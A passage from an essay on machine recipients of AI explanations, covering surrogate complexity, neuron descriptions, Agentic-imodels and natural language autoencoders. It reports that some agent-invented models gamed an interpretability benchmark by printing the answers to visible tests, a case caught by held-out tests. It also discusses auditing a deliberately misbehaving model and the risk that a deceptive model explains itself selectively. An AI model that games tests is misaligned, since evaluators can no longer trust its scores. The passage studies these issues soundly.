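Barbiero and colleagues consider predicting a model's outputs "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability. Besides the rule about concepts, they require the model to discard irrelevant details of its input and to have a structure that the recipient can reason with. On this view, sparsity and linearity are useful only for recipients who think in those terms, and a different recipient might need something else. But they take the set of models that a person can reason with as given. Finding out which models belong in that set would again require testing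 people.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) presents a related framework that explicitly allows other AI systems as recipients. The researchers also examined Steerling-8B, a language model built around about 33,000 labelled concepts that people can look up. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them at a time, which the researchers note is still too many for a person to inspect or combine. Forcing the model to use only 16 made its predictions worse. A program can easily handle 500 concepts, so a version of the model could be interpretable to a program but not to the person who runs it.

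### Complexity for a particular observer

In *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2025) let the recipient decide what counts as complex. They work with *equivariant* models, in which certain changes to the input always produce a matching change in the output. For example, shifting a picture to the left might shift a map of its edges by the same amount.

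Their "observer" consists of a set of permitted translations and a price for each building block of a model. The complexity of a model is the total price of its blocks. The distance between a surrogate $g$ and a black box $b$ is the average gap between their outputs, using whichever permitted translations make it smallest. If both models have the same inputs and outputs and the observer does not translate anything, this is the ordinary disagreement rate, or 1 minus fidelity. The surrogate explains the black box to the observer, at level $\varepsilon$, if

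$$\text{distance}(b, g) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{complexity}(g) \le \text{complexity}(b)$$

They illustrated this with MNIST, comparing a network with much smaller models under two sets of prices. One observer charges for each parameter and the other for each nonlinear operation:

| Model | Parameters | Nonlinear operations | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 228,010 | 37,578 | |
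| Network with no hidden layer | 7,850 | 10 | 90.9% |
| Pattern matcher | 1,710 | 180 | 92.4% |

The pattern matcher searches the whole picture for 170 small patches cut from training images and adds up how well they match. It is the simplest of the three for the observer who counts parameters, but not for the one who counts nonlinear operations. Even the parameter count is debatable, because the figure of 1,710 includes ten weights for each patch plus ten constants but leaves out the pixels in the patches. Colombini and colleagues did not ask any people how much each parameter or operation should count toward complexity, and they trained the small models on the true digits instead of the network's answers.

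If an observer doesn't know how a model works, Colombini and colleagues treat the model as a single block with infinite complexity, so any known model with finite complexity is simpler. For the applicant, who can't see inside the lender's network, the tree with 40,000 branches therefore meets the complexity condition, as does a tree with three. A surrogate can fail for the applicant only if it doesn't match the network closely enough. The lender's engineers know how the network works, so its complexity is finite for them, and the tree might fail. An exact copy of the network would still pass, because the formula allows the two complexities to be equal.

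So a definition that appears to require simplicity comes very close to the view that matching the black box is enough, at least for outsiders. Colombini and colleagues could avoid this by setting a maximum effort that the observer will accept, much as LIME limits the number of words.

### Language models as readers

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used a language model, GPT-4, as both explainer and recipient. They gave it passages of text that activated a particular neuron in an older model, GPT-2, and had it write a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on other text. The closer the predictions were to the neuron's actual activity, the higher the description scored. This let the researchers score descriptions of a very large number of neurons without asking people to read them.

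Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score cannot distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that merely accompanies it. If a neuron responds to dates, the explanation "names of months" might score well on newspaper articles but fail on a spreadsheet with dates in numerals.

Researchers have since used language models as the recipients of whole models. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, wanted statistical models that AI agents could interpret when analysing data. They wrote 200 tests in which a language model is given only a printed description of a fitted model and has to, for example, predict an output, name the most important feature or find an input that would produce a given output. The share of correct answers is the fitted model's interpretability score.

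The researchers then asked coding agents to invent new kinds of models that scored well on the tests and also predicted accurately. The agents could see 43 of the tests, and the researchers held back the other 157. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 but predicted poorly because it is so simple. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, predicted best among the existing methods but scored only 0.17. One of the new models, HingeEBM, scored 0.71 and predicted almost as well as TabPFN.

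Short descriptions helped machines too. The agents usually capped the size of the description, for example by setting a maximum depth for a tree. Existing models whose descriptions grow with the data were among the hardest for the language model to interpret. A language model that has to read a description is therefore a different kind of recipient from a program that can run or search the model. The search program can handle a tree with 40,000 branches, but a language model reading the same tree as text might do badly.

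Some of the new models were readable partly because their descriptions were not exact. HingeEBM prints a simple slope for each feature but predicts with a more complicated formula. The language model is therefore reading a surrogate, which, as with any surrogate, may differ from the model that makes the predictions.

Other models inflated their scores by printing the answers to the 43 visible tests in their descriptions. Singh and colleagues detected this because the scores dropped on the hidden tests. Anyone who uses a machine to judge explanations needs tests that are hidden from the explainer.

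The new models also helped AI agents to analyse 13 real data sets. A language model graded the analyses against those of human experts, and average grades rose by 8% to 73%, with the weakest agents gaining most. On data about mortgages, the printed slopes showed a small effect of gender, and one agent's grade rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10. Singh and colleagues do not know whether people would also find the models easier to interpret. They fitted the models to data rather than to a black box, so none of the models was a surrogate, and the gains show only that a machine can use readable models.

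### Language models as explainers

Language models can also describe the inside of other language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy receives the original model's internal activity at a single token, which is a long list of numbers, and describes it in English. The other reads the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both for a close reconstruction:

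$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activity, $V$ turns it into text, and $R$ turns the text back into numbers. For several Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

The recipient during training is $R$, a machine, and the formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of text, then penalised $V$ for drifting from that style.

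Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text *identifies* the activity. A library's shelf mark is enough to find the right book but gives very little information about its contents. Likewise, a description could be enough to reconstruct the numbers and still be wrong about what they represent.

An experiment on the Alignment Forum, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, supports them. The experimenters trained two such systems on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's honest summaries and the other from statements that Claude had made false on purpose. Another Claude model then compared the claims in the final descriptions with the original text:

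| Starting point | Variation captured | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Honest summaries | 70% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 68% | 0.7% |

If we treat $R$ as Dhurandhar and colleagues' recipient and compare it with always guessing the average activity, δ is 0.30 for the honest start and 0.32 for the false one, so the machine benefits almost equally from both. A person who believed the descriptions would be misled by both, but more often by the false one.

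The experimenters suggest that a few true details may account for most of the reconstruction quality, since even the false descriptions usually quote the last word correctly. The system that Anthropic trained for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more reliable. About 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were plausible. Yet it captured only 61% of the variation, less than either of the small systems, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether people should believe the text.

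The descriptions do contain information that other models can use. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to infer facts such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. It did better when given descriptions of its own activity at four to eight random points in the text than when given the text itself, for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

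People have benefited too, mainly by treating the descriptions as leads to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. In another case, the description of a half-written poem suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, and used $R$ to convert the change into numbers. Adding these numbers to the model's activity changed the rhyme about half the time. This result is better evidence than the reconstruction because it depends on what the original model does.

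### What a person gains from an explanation only a machine can use

The refused applicant can't read her tree, but she can test her program's advice, such as paying off 6,000 of debt, by asking the lender to run the application with that change. If the output also includes a claim that no smaller payment would work, she can't check it with a single application. She has to trust both the program and the tree's match to the network for all smaller payments.

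What she gains depends partly on whether someone can check the answer without using the explanation. The engineers who found the faulty translations could look at the training data, and the chip-making engineer could count the wafers. When nobody can make such a check, a proof may replace it if the match is exact, as it did for Chang and colleagues' simulated car.

Researchers can also transfer what one model has learned into a form that people can use. Dhurandhar and colleagues used a random forest to improve a sparse linear model that predicted whether people would find a smell pleasant. The linear model's error fell from 32% to 26%, close to the forest's 24%. The researchers showed its five most important features to experts, who recognised them as describing a molecule's shape and how charge moves within it, and began further studies. The linear model was the formal recipient, but the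 experts could use the result because the model was short enough to read.

A program that only answers questions is less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask. If the lender's network rejects people who have been in the same job for more than 15 years, an applicant who asks only about her debts may never find out. Someone reading a short list of rules might notice that odd rule, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed the large weight on bathrooms.

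Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the explainer take more initiative. A language model would talk with a person, work out what she already knows and decide what to teach her next. They would judge success by how well she understands afterwards, so the final recipient is again a person. Because the model decides what to teach, it can also leave things out. They warn that the approach may sacrifice completeness, and that it suits high-stakes safety work less well when the model might be deceptive.

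An independent machine can do some of the searching instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's internal activity found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, even without access to the training data that caused the misbehaviour. They didn't need to be told which question to ask about the model. A lender could give an agent the 40,000-branch tree and a similarly open instruction to look for strange refusals. If the agent reported the rule about long service, a loan officer could confirm it by sending the network a few pairs of applications that differed only in years on the job.
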